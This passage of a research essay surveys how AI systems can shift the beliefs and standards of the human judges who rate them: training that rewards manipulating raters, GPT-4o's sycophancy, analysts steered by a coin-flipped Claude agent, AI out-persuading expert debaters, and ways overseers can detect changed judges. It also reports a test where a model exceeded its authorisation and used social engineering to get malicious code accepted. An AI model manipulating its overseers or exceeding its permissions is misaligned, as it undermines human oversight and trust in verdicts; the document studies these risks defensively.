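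The episode is the clearest example of the argument in a real product, though the evidence is messy. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and called its explanation an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward. Its account also covers how the model behaved and how people rated it, but not whether users' beliefs or values changed.

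### Payoffs that arrive later

Training adds up the rewards for a system's actions over a stretch of interaction called an *episode*. The length of the episode affects which kinds of influence training rewards. A booking assistant can gain reward within an episode by lying just before the user rates it, or by first spending several turns winning the user over. A system could also make a judge easier to please in future episodes without gaining anything in the current one.

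In the earlier comparison of policies A and B, B changed the judge's values. Scored by the values the judge held in each round, B did worse than A in the first round but better over all ten. Training that treated each round as a separate episode would choose A, because it would not reward the system for making the judge more compliant in later rounds. But such short-horizon training doesn't protect against manipulation that works immediately. If an answer that lowers the judge's standards also wins more approval now, training will favour it, and the judge will change as a side effect.

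Such side effects can last. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of the change in participants' opinions remained a month after their conversations with GPT-4o. Those were political opinions, and judges' standards for AI outputs may be either more or less stable than those opinions. But if a developer collects new verdicts from judges whose standards have changed, the new standards become part of the next reward, even if no system was ever rewarded for changing them.

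Developers can also account for later outcomes in training without lengthening the episodes. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active a week or two later. OpenAI's first statement on the GPT‑4o incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help against flattery that people soon tire of. It could make matters worse if the surest way to satisfy people in the long term is to change what satisfies them, as Alice's assistant did by making her content with a bad diet. A developer could reduce this risk by having someone who has not been using the system judge whether users' lives or work have improved.

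There is little evidence yet about systems that learn to change a judge now to get better verdicts later. The harmful behaviour that Williams and colleagues reported came from conversations of one or two steps. They also tried training on conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and the extra steps didn't make the behaviour noticeably worse. They attributed these results to the training method and expected better methods to make manipulation more effective.

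### Beliefs, but not yet values

The studies that measured changes in human participants mostly measured beliefs. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators whether an answer or program was correct, and the evaluators became more likely to be wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues measured support for policies, which depends on both beliefs and values. Of the instructions they tested, telling the model to provide facts and evidence was the most persuasive. Telling it to use moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's moral outlook, worked worse than simply telling it to be persuasive. This suggests that people mainly changed their minds about facts, but nobody checked whether their priorities had changed.

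Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer to studying values. They used an automated tool to check 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort people's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For value judgments, the sign was someone handing a moral question over to the AI, such as whether a partner was "toxic". Severe cases of any kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than usual.

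Training on those ratings could therefore reward an AI for making people's moral judgments for them. The link may not be causal, since people who like to defer might both ask for such judgments and rate them highly. A person can also let an AI answer a moral question without adopting new values. Sharma and colleagues could rarely observe users' values directly, so they mainly measured the potential for harm.

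They did find some people who had sent messages the AI wrote for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Those people could still tell that the message didn't express what they cared about, so their values had probably not changed. Someone whose values had changed to match the message would have had nothing to regret, and might have given the conversation a thumbs-up.

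## How far AI systems move human judgement today

If training rewards persuasion, the damage depends partly on how much an AI system can sway the people who judge it. Two experiments published in 2026 give the best measurements so far. In one, analysts made decisions alongside an AI agent that argued for an option chosen by coin flip. In the other, AI systems competed with champion debaters and professional fundraisers to change people's minds.

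### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) describes a randomised trial that put the coin-flip case from earlier into practice. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused what, spent about an hour with Claude Code analysing data for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service for its farms, and each analyst had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend expanding or ending it.

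As Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, explains, the task included four analytical decisions with two reasonable options each:

- measure productivity as crop yield per hectare, or as yield per unit of operating cost
- adjust for differences between farms, or compare how the farms changed over time
- estimate the effect for all member farms, or only for those enrolled in the service
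- count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more

A coin flip for each analyst and each decision determined which option the agent would favour, and another did the same for the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts did not know about the coin flips, and none guessed.

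The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, where chance alone would give 50%. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If no analyst reacted against the agent's advice, the coin flip that assigned the agent's side determined the outcome of 72 in every 100 decisions. In the other 28, the analysts would have made the same choice whichever option the agent favoured. The agent happened to favour that choice in half of them, which brings the total to 86.

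When analysts had already taken a side before the agent gave its view, they switched in 60% of cases if the agent disagreed with them and in 6% if it agreed, according to RedUSERS's *Anthropic advierte sobre la influencia de los agentes* (2026). But in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives, according to KIberblick.

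The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its support for expanding or ending the service moved recommendations by 17 points, a shift that was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The trial could easily have missed a modest effect because it collected only one recommendation from each of 50 people.

The agent still had a large indirect influence on the recommendation. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%, and the choice of method affected whether the estimate reached that level. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues predicted each analyst's recommendation using only the coin flips for the four analytical decisions. The predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An overseer who checked only the last step for undue influence would have found little, because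 the agent did most of its steering earlier.

The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from looking at the data and then picking the analysis with the most striking result. Late registration can hardly explain the 86%, which is a simple count of how often people agreed with a coin. It would matter more if the trial's main conclusion depended on one of the borderline results.

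### Persuaded, or just going along?

After the task, the analysts explained their choices without access to the agent. In these explanations, 77% repeated at least one of its arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. RedUSERS reports that the agent had influenced these analysts as much as it had influenced those who gave it more of the credit. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI does not measure how much it influenced them.

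An analyst can repeat an agent's argument without being convinced by it. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along". One analyst may have thought both options were fine, accepted the agent's to save time, and repeated its argument later when asked for a reason. Another may have come to believe that yield per hectare really was the better measure. Both would record the same choice, but the first would probably choose differently next time with a different agent, whereas the second might apply the new belief in other work.

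Going along with the agent was not unreasonable, since the researchers had chosen decisions where either option was defensible. The agent was also useful. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 11 other recruits chose not to use it, and that 55% of their analyses had serious errors in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with AI. Their analyses also reportedly took a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. These recruits are a poor comparison group because they were few and self-selected, but it would be natural to trust an agent on judgement calls after watching it write good code.

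The trial therefore shows that experts often let an agent decide when the facts don't determine the answer, and much of the work of human judges involves such decisions. It doesn't show that experts will accept a bad option 86% of the time.

Expertise did not clearly help analysts resist the agent's influence. According to IT之家, experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI had no reliable effect on how far they followed the agent, although a sample of 50 is too small to rule out moderate differences. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to the farming problem. Older studies of experts had similar results. In one experiment, according to The Transmitter, estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience saw listings with altered prices. The prices influenced their valuations as much as students', though most of the estate agents denied this while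 the students admitted it. In another study, the six most skilled of 50 mammogram readers became worse at finding difficult cancers when they used an automated detection tool.

An agent in ordinary use has preferences even though no coin flip assigns it a side. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Many analysts using the same model would therefore tend to reach the same conclusion, and an outsider might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. A panel of judges who all rely on one AI assistant has the same problem.

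An earlier experiment, reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025), tested whether people would also accept options that were bad for them. In it, 233 participants discussed financial and emotional decisions with an AI assistant. Some got an assistant meant to help them, while others got one with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option. Some of these manipulative assistants were also given a set of psychological tactics.

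In financial decisions, 62% of people who talked to an assistant with a hidden aim but no list of tactics moved towards harmful options, compared with 36% of those who talked to a helpful assistant. In emotional decisions, the figures were 42% and 13%. The differences, roughly 26 and 29 points, are the better measure of the hidden aim's effect because some people moved towards harmful options even with the helpful assistant. Giving the assistant with the hidden aim a list of tactics made almost no difference. Akbulut and colleagues' policy study found something similar: manipulative cues added little when the model already had a side to argue.

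### AI against expert persuaders

The Anthropic trial measured choices in a shared task. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured changes of opinion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, and compared AI systems with people who persuade for sport or for a living. They collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants across four experiments. They did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

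In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position on a 100-point scale. They then exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were leading models from several companies, instructed to rely on facts and evidence.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
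|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The humans had good reason to try hard. About the top tenth of the tournament's 1,154 entrants went on to face the AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, earned £140 an hour.

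Even the most persuasive human had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average in the same experiments. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters a further eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how much each of their past conversations had shifted the other person's view, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could easily have been chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive.

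In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, talking to one of the firm's canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. So the AI's advantage extends beyond stated opinions to donations, at least when the amount is small.

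### Why the AI won

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. To test whether this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and kept its messages to roughly the length of the debaters'. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

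Participants stayed in the conversation about as long with the restricted AI as with the unrestricted one, so the unrestricted AI's extra persuasion did not come from more turns, but probably from what it could fit into each one. Multiplying average message length by average number of turns gives about 1,900 words from the unrestricted AI and 350 from the restricted one.

Because participants were randomly assigned to one version or the other, this is good evidence that *throughput*, the amount of text a persuader delivers in a given time, caused the difference. The researchers restricted speed and length together, so the study cannot separate their effects. An interface that limits both would not necessarily make an AI harmless, since the restricted version was still as persuasive as world-class debaters who had been trained to beat it.

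The study attributes the AI's persuasiveness to the number of factual claims it made. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

This part of the evidence is weaker, because no one randomly assigned persuaders to make more or fewer claims while holding everything else fixed. The debaters' results also suggest that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. A rise of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that the coached debaters made only four or five per conversation, yet they did as well as the restricted AI, which made 12.

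If claims do matter, it is unclear why, and Hackenburg and colleagues' data do not distinguish between the possible explanations. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a long list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The first two effects could be rational persuasion, but the third is manipulation if training or instructions favoured long lists in order to produce it.

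Participants were bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims also made people feel they had learned a lot, just as true ones did.

### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, between five and ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from the three opinion experiments rated the same policies again. For this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

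The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, but they found no sign that the people who returned differed between the AI and human groups in a way that could explain the result. An earlier study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that well over a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Both studies suggest that one conversation has a small lasting effect, but they used different models and procedures, so it would be unwise to combine their results into a single estimate of how fast the effect fades.

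How reassuring this is depends on when a person's opinion is used. A voter may talk to a chatbot in May and vote in October, when most of the effect has gone. A judge usually records a verdict within minutes, so the immediate effect is the relevant one. The verdict stays in the training data even if the judge later changes their mind.

Suppose judges rate many plans from 0 to 100, with ratings spread evenly across the scale, and approve anything above 60. If a persuader immediately raises every rating by 13 points, another 13% of the plans will be approved, all originally rated between 47 and 60. Clearly bad plans will still fail. The 13-point figure comes from political opinions, and ratings of AI outputs may move more or less, but the example shows why persuasion should do the most damage when plans are borderline. Those are also the plans for which an auditor will find it hardest to say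 that a particular approval was wrong.

### Does laboratory persuasion transfer?

Researchers disagree about how much these results matter outside experiments. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. In their view, people can already find far more misinformation than they consume, so producing more of it, or making it more convincing, changes little unless it reaches people who want it. They wrote before the large studies of persuasive conversation, but their point about reach does not depend on how persuasive a message is.

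Hackenburg and colleagues partly agree, acknowledging that people's exposure to messages usually varies much more than the messages' persuasiveness. For example, a chatbot that moves opinions by 13 points but reaches only 1% of voters changes the average by 0.13 points, while a slogan that moves people by one point and reaches 20% of them changes it by 0.2. Few people would spend 14 minutes discussing an assigned policy with a stranger if nobody paid them. Platforms can also block automated accounts, and friends or doctors may persuade people in ways that strangers cannot.

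Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and campaigns have begun to use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. Earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite suggests that telling people a message came from an AI does not make it less persuasive. Repeated conversations might maintain an effect that fades after a single conversation, though the follow-up did not test this.

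The sceptics currently have the better case on elections, because a large effect per conversation need not produce a large total effect when most people never have the conversation. But their best argument depends on people being free to ignore the persuader.

### Which limits protect a judge

A judge can't ignore what an AI system wrote, because reading it is the job, and one who stops halfway through still has to record a verdict. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour to engage with a persuader, so their experiment is quite a good model for a rating job, though an odd one for an election. However, their participants could end the conversation after the second exchange.

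Limits on access don't protect judges much either, because the oversight process delivers a system's output straight to them, while a political chatbot has to find its audience. A judge may hear about a plan only from the system that wrote it, whereas voters also hear from rival campaigns, their families and the news. A judge who opens a new plan also usually has no opinion about it yet, while voters often have long-standing loyalties. Similarly, the agent in the Anthropic trial usually spoke before the analysts had taken a side.

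Knowing that the persuader is an AI is not enough protection. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did not know for certain what they were talking to, whereas a judge normally does. But the analysts knew they were working with an AI agent and still followed it.

Other differences favour the judge. Many verdicts concern facts that someone can check, for example by running code, whereas people can't test an immigration policy before deciding whether to support it. Participants in the opinion experiments had little to lose by changing their minds, while a judge may have a reputation to protect, a colleague who reviews the same work, or pay that depends on accuracy. Some judges also have hours to decide instead of minutes. These protections can fail in practice, as they did for the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of permission prompts,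 but developers can strengthen them.

Researchers also told the AI to take a side in all these experiments, whereas a system under review might have no tendency to persuade anyone. The experiments show what current models can do when told to argue for a side, but they don't measure how often training leads models to do so without being told.

There is some evidence that a model may try to win a verdict by persuasion without being asked. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, describes a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 in which a model went beyond what the testers had authorised, including by using social engineering to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer is a judge in the sense used here because they decide whether to accept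 code. One incident doesn't show how often such attempts happen or succeed, but it makes the possibility less speculative.

The same review covers two years of AISI research, with dozens of studies and more than 80,000 participants. It concludes that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. This is not independent confirmation of Hackenburg and colleagues' result, because several of them work at AISI and the institute funded their experiments. Still, the number of participants makes it unlikely that the basic effect is due to chance. Recruiting more people to discuss politics would not show whether the effect is as large for paid evaluators of AI outputs.

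### Opinions and choices, but not lasting values

None of these studies directly measured a lasting change in values. The AI persuaders mostly supplied facts, so changes in belief probably explain much of their effect on support for policies. The small effect that remained months later could come from remembered facts, changed priorities or both.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that decisions like those in its trial often depend on the experience and values of whoever makes them. The choice between counting every farm equally and giving bigger producers more weight, for example, is partly about whose gains matter. An analyst who followed the agent on this may have applied different values in the report without adopting them. To find out whether the analyst had adopted them, the researchers would have had to ask the same person about a similar trade-off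 later, without the agent.

Sharma and colleagues studied the potential of ordinary Claude conversations to distort someone's value judgements, but did not measure whether anyone's values changed. According to Anthropic, about one in 2,100 conversations had severe potential to do this, and about one in 70 had mild potential. Rates of potential distortion of any kind were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

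The donation experiment offers perhaps the best clue about lasting change, though it was not designed to test values. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. If the AI's conversations had made people care much more about the charity's work, some should have kept giving more. The AI had mainly told them what their money could achieve, and they may have forgotten this. A small change in what they cared about could have gone undetected, since they had only £1 to divide.

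## Detecting that a judge has been changed

An overseer cannot tell from a verdict alone whether an AI system changed the person who gave it. The easiest way to get more evidence is to ask the judge.

### Asking the judge

Asking judges whether the AI influenced them measures what they think happened. The method requires only that they answer honestly, but honest answers can be wrong. For example, the analysts who followed a coin flip mostly said the result was their own.

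Knowing about an influence doesn't always help people notice its effects. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a 1997 experiment in which a computer praised people for their performance in a guessing game. The researchers repeatedly told some participants that the praise had nothing to do with how well they had played. These participants still rated their performance higher than people who got generic feedback. In a study from March 2026, people wrote essays with autocomplete suggestions that favoured one side of a contentious issue. Their attitudes moved towards that side, most didn't notice, and warning them beforehand made no difference.

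Requarth also points out that spotting a bad suggestion is a different skill from noticing that one's whole sense of a problem has shifted. A judge could reject every comment an AI makes about a plan and still spend the review on the questions those comments raised.

Some people are wrong about whether they saw AI output. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), about 20% of participants answered incorrectly when asked whether their search results had included an AI summary.

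Self-reports can also fail to show that a protection works. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested defenses against manipulative chatbots. One defense made participants comply less often with the manipulation, but they did not report being more aware of it. In an exploratory analysis, people who trusted AI more complied slightly more often and reported less awareness, so judges who are easier to manipulate may be less likely to ask for help.

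A judge's report that an AI pressured them is a good reason to investigate, but a judge's denial is weak evidence that nothing happened.

### Testing values before and after

An overseer can give judges the same test before and after they work with an AI system. To detect a change in values, the test has to hold the facts fixed. Otherwise, a judge who approves more plans afterward may simply have come to believe that the plans are safer.

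One way to do this is to give the judge the facts. The judge in the earlier example gave safety a weight of 0.7 and usefulness a weight of 0.3, and approved plans that scored at least 60. Suppose the test contains short descriptions of two plans, each with safety and usefulness scores that the judge is told to accept.

| Test plan | Original judge | Weight on safety falls to 0.4 | Pass mark falls to 50 |
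|---|---|---|---|
| Safety 40, usefulness 80 | 52, reject | 64, approve | 52, approve |
| Safety 80, usefulness 40 | 68, approve | 56, reject | 68, approve |

The first plan alone would show that something had changed, but not what. Adding the second distinguishes a judge who cares less about safety from one who has become more lenient about everything. The test only works if judges accept the stated scores, and it misses changes in anything the plans don't vary, such as how much the judge cares about fairness. Judges who remember their first answers may also repeat them to stay consistent.

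The closest thing to this in practice is *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), a study in which 63 researchers at Duke University rated research ideas in two waves, typically about three weeks apart. In each wave, everyone rated six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a published paper in their field. The published idea was the same both times, but the researchers weren't told beforehand that it would be. They scored each idea's overall quality from 0 to 10 and rated it on eight criteria, including originality and clarity. Zhang and colleagues could then estimate how much weight the researchers gave each criterion by checking how well it predicted the overall score.

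They found no significant change in these weights. This is some evidence that the scientists' priorities were stable over a few weeks, but 63 people are too few to rule out a modest change. The weights were also group averages, so one scientist's shift towards originality could have cancelled out another's shift away from it.

### Why a control group is needed

Between the two waves, Zhang and colleagues used the first wave of ratings to adjust their system to select ideas that scientists would like. In the second wave, the AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher on average, but the score of the published idea, which had not changed, rose by 0.44 points. Subtracting each scientist's change on the published idea leaves a drop of about 0.16 points for the AI ideas, which is well within the range of chance.

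Zhang and colleagues conclude that scientists' standards drift. Their evidence for a general upward drift is weak, since the 0.44-point rise was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). They show much more clearly that individual scientists often gave the same idea a different score the second time. A developer who looked only at the ratings of AI ideas would have credited the system with a gain it might not have caused. An overseer could also blame an AI for changing judges who would have changed anyway, through practice, fatigue or something they read.

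The repeated idea helps measure drift, but it can't be used to identify the cause. All 63 scientists also read AI-generated ideas during the study and rated them much lower than the published ones. Reading weaker ideas could have made the published idea look better the second time. To test this, the researchers would have needed a second group of scientists who rated the published idea twice without seeing any AI ideas.

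For persuasion, the overseer would randomly assign some judges to work with the AI and others to do similar work without it, then test both groups at the same two times. The estimated effect of the AI is

$$(\text{exposed}_{\text{after}} - \text{exposed}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{unexposed}_{\text{after}} - \text{unexposed}_{\text{before}})$$

Anything that affects both groups equally cancels out.

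The measured effect of an AI depends on what the unexposed group does instead. In the manipulation studies that Akbulut and colleagues ran for Google DeepMind, the control group read cards that also argued for one side, so the studies measured only how much more effect a conversation with an AI had than one-sided reading. The cards were unusually persuasive in the health study, which may partly explain why the AI seemed least effective there. On one measure, the version of the AI that was told not to deceive people did worse than the cards.

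Even with a good control group, it is hard to say why any one person changed their mind. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of cases, but in 19.3% they moved away from the AI's position, sometimes even though it had agreed with them. Some had misread which side the AI was on. A judge who ends up agreeing with an AI may therefore have reached that view for other reasons.

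### Giving the case to a fresh judge

Testing judges before and after they interact with the AI takes planning. A quicker check is to have someone who has had no contact with the AI decide a case that another judge has already decided. This check measures different things depending on what the second judge sees.

If the fresh judge sees the plan and the evidence but not the AI's argument for approval, differences between the two verdicts reflect the argument's effect. Some of that effect may be legitimate, since the argument may contain good reasons the fresh judge never heard. If the fresh judge sees exactly what the first judge saw, including the argument, the comparison tests for lasting effects of earlier work with the system. Suppose judges who have spent a month reviewing one system's plans approve 70% of a random sample, and fresh judges who see identical material approve 55%. The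 month has probably changed the first group, though possibly by teaching them to recognise good plans.

The method needs a supply of judges with similar skills, which is a problem in specialised fields, and each can serve as the fresh judge only once. It also misses any weakness the two judges share, since they will agree if, for example, a confident tone fools both. A single disagreement is weak evidence that a judge has been changed, because judges often disagree for ordinary reasons.

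### Randomising the AI's side

The coin-flip trial with analysts instead randomised which side the AI argued for. Because chance decided which side each analyst heard, a difference between the two groups' choices is good evidence that the AI's advocacy caused it. Researchers can use this method without knowing which option is correct or what the analysts would have chosen on their own.

This method can miss effects that are the same whichever side the AI takes. Suppose judges approve 40% of plans when they hear no argument from the AI, 70% when it argues for approval and 50% when it argues for rejection. The two groups that heard from the AI differ by 20 points, but their average approval rate is 60%, 20 points above the rate without an argument. The AI has made judges more lenient even when arguing against the plans, perhaps because any long and fluent discussion makes a plan seem well thought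 out. Detecting this requires a third group that hears nothing from the AI.

The method is also risky in live reviews, because half the time the AI might argue for the worse option. Overseers can instead use practice cases, or decisions where both options are defensible, as they were in the analysts' trial. The method measures how easily an AI moves judges when someone assigns it a side, so overseers can't learn from it which side the AI would have taken, or whether it would have argued at all.

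### Following a belief turn by turn

All these methods compare end points, so they can't show which part of a conversation changed the judge's mind. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersuasionTrace, a research platform built to find out. In the standard version, a participant rates their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100, then exchanges four rounds of messages with GPT-5, which argues the other side in messages of at most 300 characters. The participant rates the claim again after each message from GPT-5.

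Moore and colleagues looked for patterns in 84 conversations about whether social media are making people stupid. In 44 of them, participants' views barely changed, ending about 4 points closer to the AI's side on average. In the other 40, the average shift was about 44 points. Most of this shift came early in the conversation, and participants then moved part of the way back.

The division into two types is tentative because the researchers set their method to find two groups. They acknowledge that the groups differ mainly in how far people moved, and that distinguishing subtler patterns would take more data. If the early peak is real, a judge who records a verdict straight after the AI's opening argument may do so when the AI's influence is strongest.

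An auditor could use the same method to decide which messages to read. If a judge's estimate that a plan is safe jumps from 40% to 75% after the AI's second message, the auditor would first check that message for a false claim or an omission. To detect a change in the judge's values, the auditor would also need the judge to answer a question about priorities at each step.

The design can overstate persuasion because GPT-5 always argued against the participant's starting position, rather than for a side chosen at random. People who happen to give an unusually high first rating tend to give a lower one next time, even if nobody persuades them, and in this design that drop counts as a success for the AI. Moore and colleagues included a control group that talked about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. The AI moved people significantly more than those conversations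 did, so persuasion probably explains much of the change. But there were only nine control conversations, which is too few for a good estimate of how much.

Asking judges the same question repeatedly may also change their answers, for instance by encouraging them to stick to what they said before. Asking only a randomly chosen half of the judges during the conversation, and all of them at the end, would show whether the earlier questions affected the final answers.

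Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so developers may want to use AI models as simulated judges. Moore and colleagues tested this with a persuader that only repeated that a claim was true, or that it was false. Two ordinary simulated listeners changed their beliefs more in response to this persuader than to GPT-5. Among six persuaders, including several leading models, it ranked second with one of these listeners and first with the other. It ranked last with the researchers' own simulation, which kept an explicit record of related beliefs and updated them step by step. Even that simulation was only slightly better than the others at reproducing how particular people's beliefs had changed, so none of them can yet replace human judges in a test of persuasion.

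### How many judges it takes

Suppose an overseer wants to detect a 5-point shift in ratings on a 100-point scale, and judges' ratings have a standard deviation of 25. The overseer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no real effect, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it exists. In the standard formula for comparing two equal groups, these requirements contribute the values 1.96 and 0.84. With a standard deviation σ and a shift δ, the number of judges needed in each group is

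$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 25^2}{5^2} = 392$$

Detecting a 5-point shift takes 392 judges in each of two groups, or 784 in total. Halving the shift quadruples the number of judges needed, so a 10-point shift takes 98 per group and a 1-point shift takes 9,800.

Testing everyone beforehand reduces the number of judges needed, because the analysis can adjust for some of the initial differences between them. If first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the first rating multiplies the number needed by 1 − 0.6², or 0.64, so about 251 judges per group are enough. The calculation also assumes that judges respond independently. If they all review the same three plans, the result may reflect something peculiar to those plans, however many judges take part.

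Large companies can afford numbers like these, and a small shift may be worth finding, because it could still get some borderline plans approved.

It is much harder to prove that one particular judge has changed. From the two scores each scientist gave the published idea, Zhang and colleagues estimated that a single rating had a typical error of 1.585 points on the 10-point scale. A change is the difference between two ratings, each with its own error, so the smallest change that would be convincing in one person is

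$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 1.585 \approx 4.4$$

A scientist's rating of an idea would have to rise from 3 to nearly 7.5 before anyone could be confident that the scientist's view had really changed.

Collecting more ratings reduces the error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point shift in one scientist's ratings, equivalent to 5 points out of 100, researchers would need the scientist to rate about 158 ideas both before and after, assuming the errors are independent. That is impractical for a busy scientist but possible for a full-time rater. Even then, the test would show that the rater had changed, but not that the AI was responsible. In practice, an overseer will usually be able to tell that a system shifts judges in general, but not which verdicts it altered. The remedy then has to be a change to the whole oversight process, because the overseer won't know which judges to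 retrain.

Averages can also hide large changes. If an AI makes the lenient half of judges 10 points more lenient and the strict half 10 points stricter, the average stays the same. An overseer should also check whether the spread of ratings has changed.

### Attempts and effects

AI developers have begun to test their models for manipulation before release. Google DeepMind's tests are the most developed. They measure separately how often a model tries to manipulate people and how much it changes them, which Akbulut and colleagues call *propensity* and *efficacy*.

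The researchers measured propensity by using a language model to search conversations for manipulative cues, after checking its accuracy against thousands of human annotations. They measured efficacy by comparing the AI's effect with that of the cards. Their policy study found that more manipulative cues do not necessarily produce a larger effect.

People were less likely to move towards the AI's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the AI may have used fear and guilt mainly when people were already resisting.

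The AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health, and participants in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. So an overseer can't assume, for example, that a model that failed to influence British adults on public policy will also fail to influence Indian contractors rating medical answers.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company used such tests when deciding whether to release a model. In a study of 610 people, Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than the cards on most measures. It was not significantly more persuasive than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it used manipulative cues more often. The company based its decision mainly on efficacy and concluded that the model had not come close to the alert threshold.

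That is a reasonable way to assess the risk the company had in mind, which is that someone might use the model to manipulate the public. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation under misuse, separately from misalignment. The risk to judges is different, because a model might learn to manipulate them without anyone telling it to. The most relevant result for that risk may be that Gemini 3 Pro also used more cues than its predecessor when told only to help the user decide, although this had little influence on the company's decision. A chatbot played the user in those conversations, and Akbulut and colleagues found that models use more cues with simulated users than with real ones. Still, an increase that nobody asked for is a reason to check whether training has been rewarding manipulation, even if the cues don't yet work very well.

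Other developers test much less. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a game in which the model tries to get another AI to say a secret codeword within 15 turns. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, down from 13% for Grok 4, and xAI concluded that the model's persuasiveness did not pose significant risks. The game involves no people, so it doesn't measure a model's effect on human beliefs or values. A low score might also mean only that the model is bad at this game.

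### Deciding whether a change is bad

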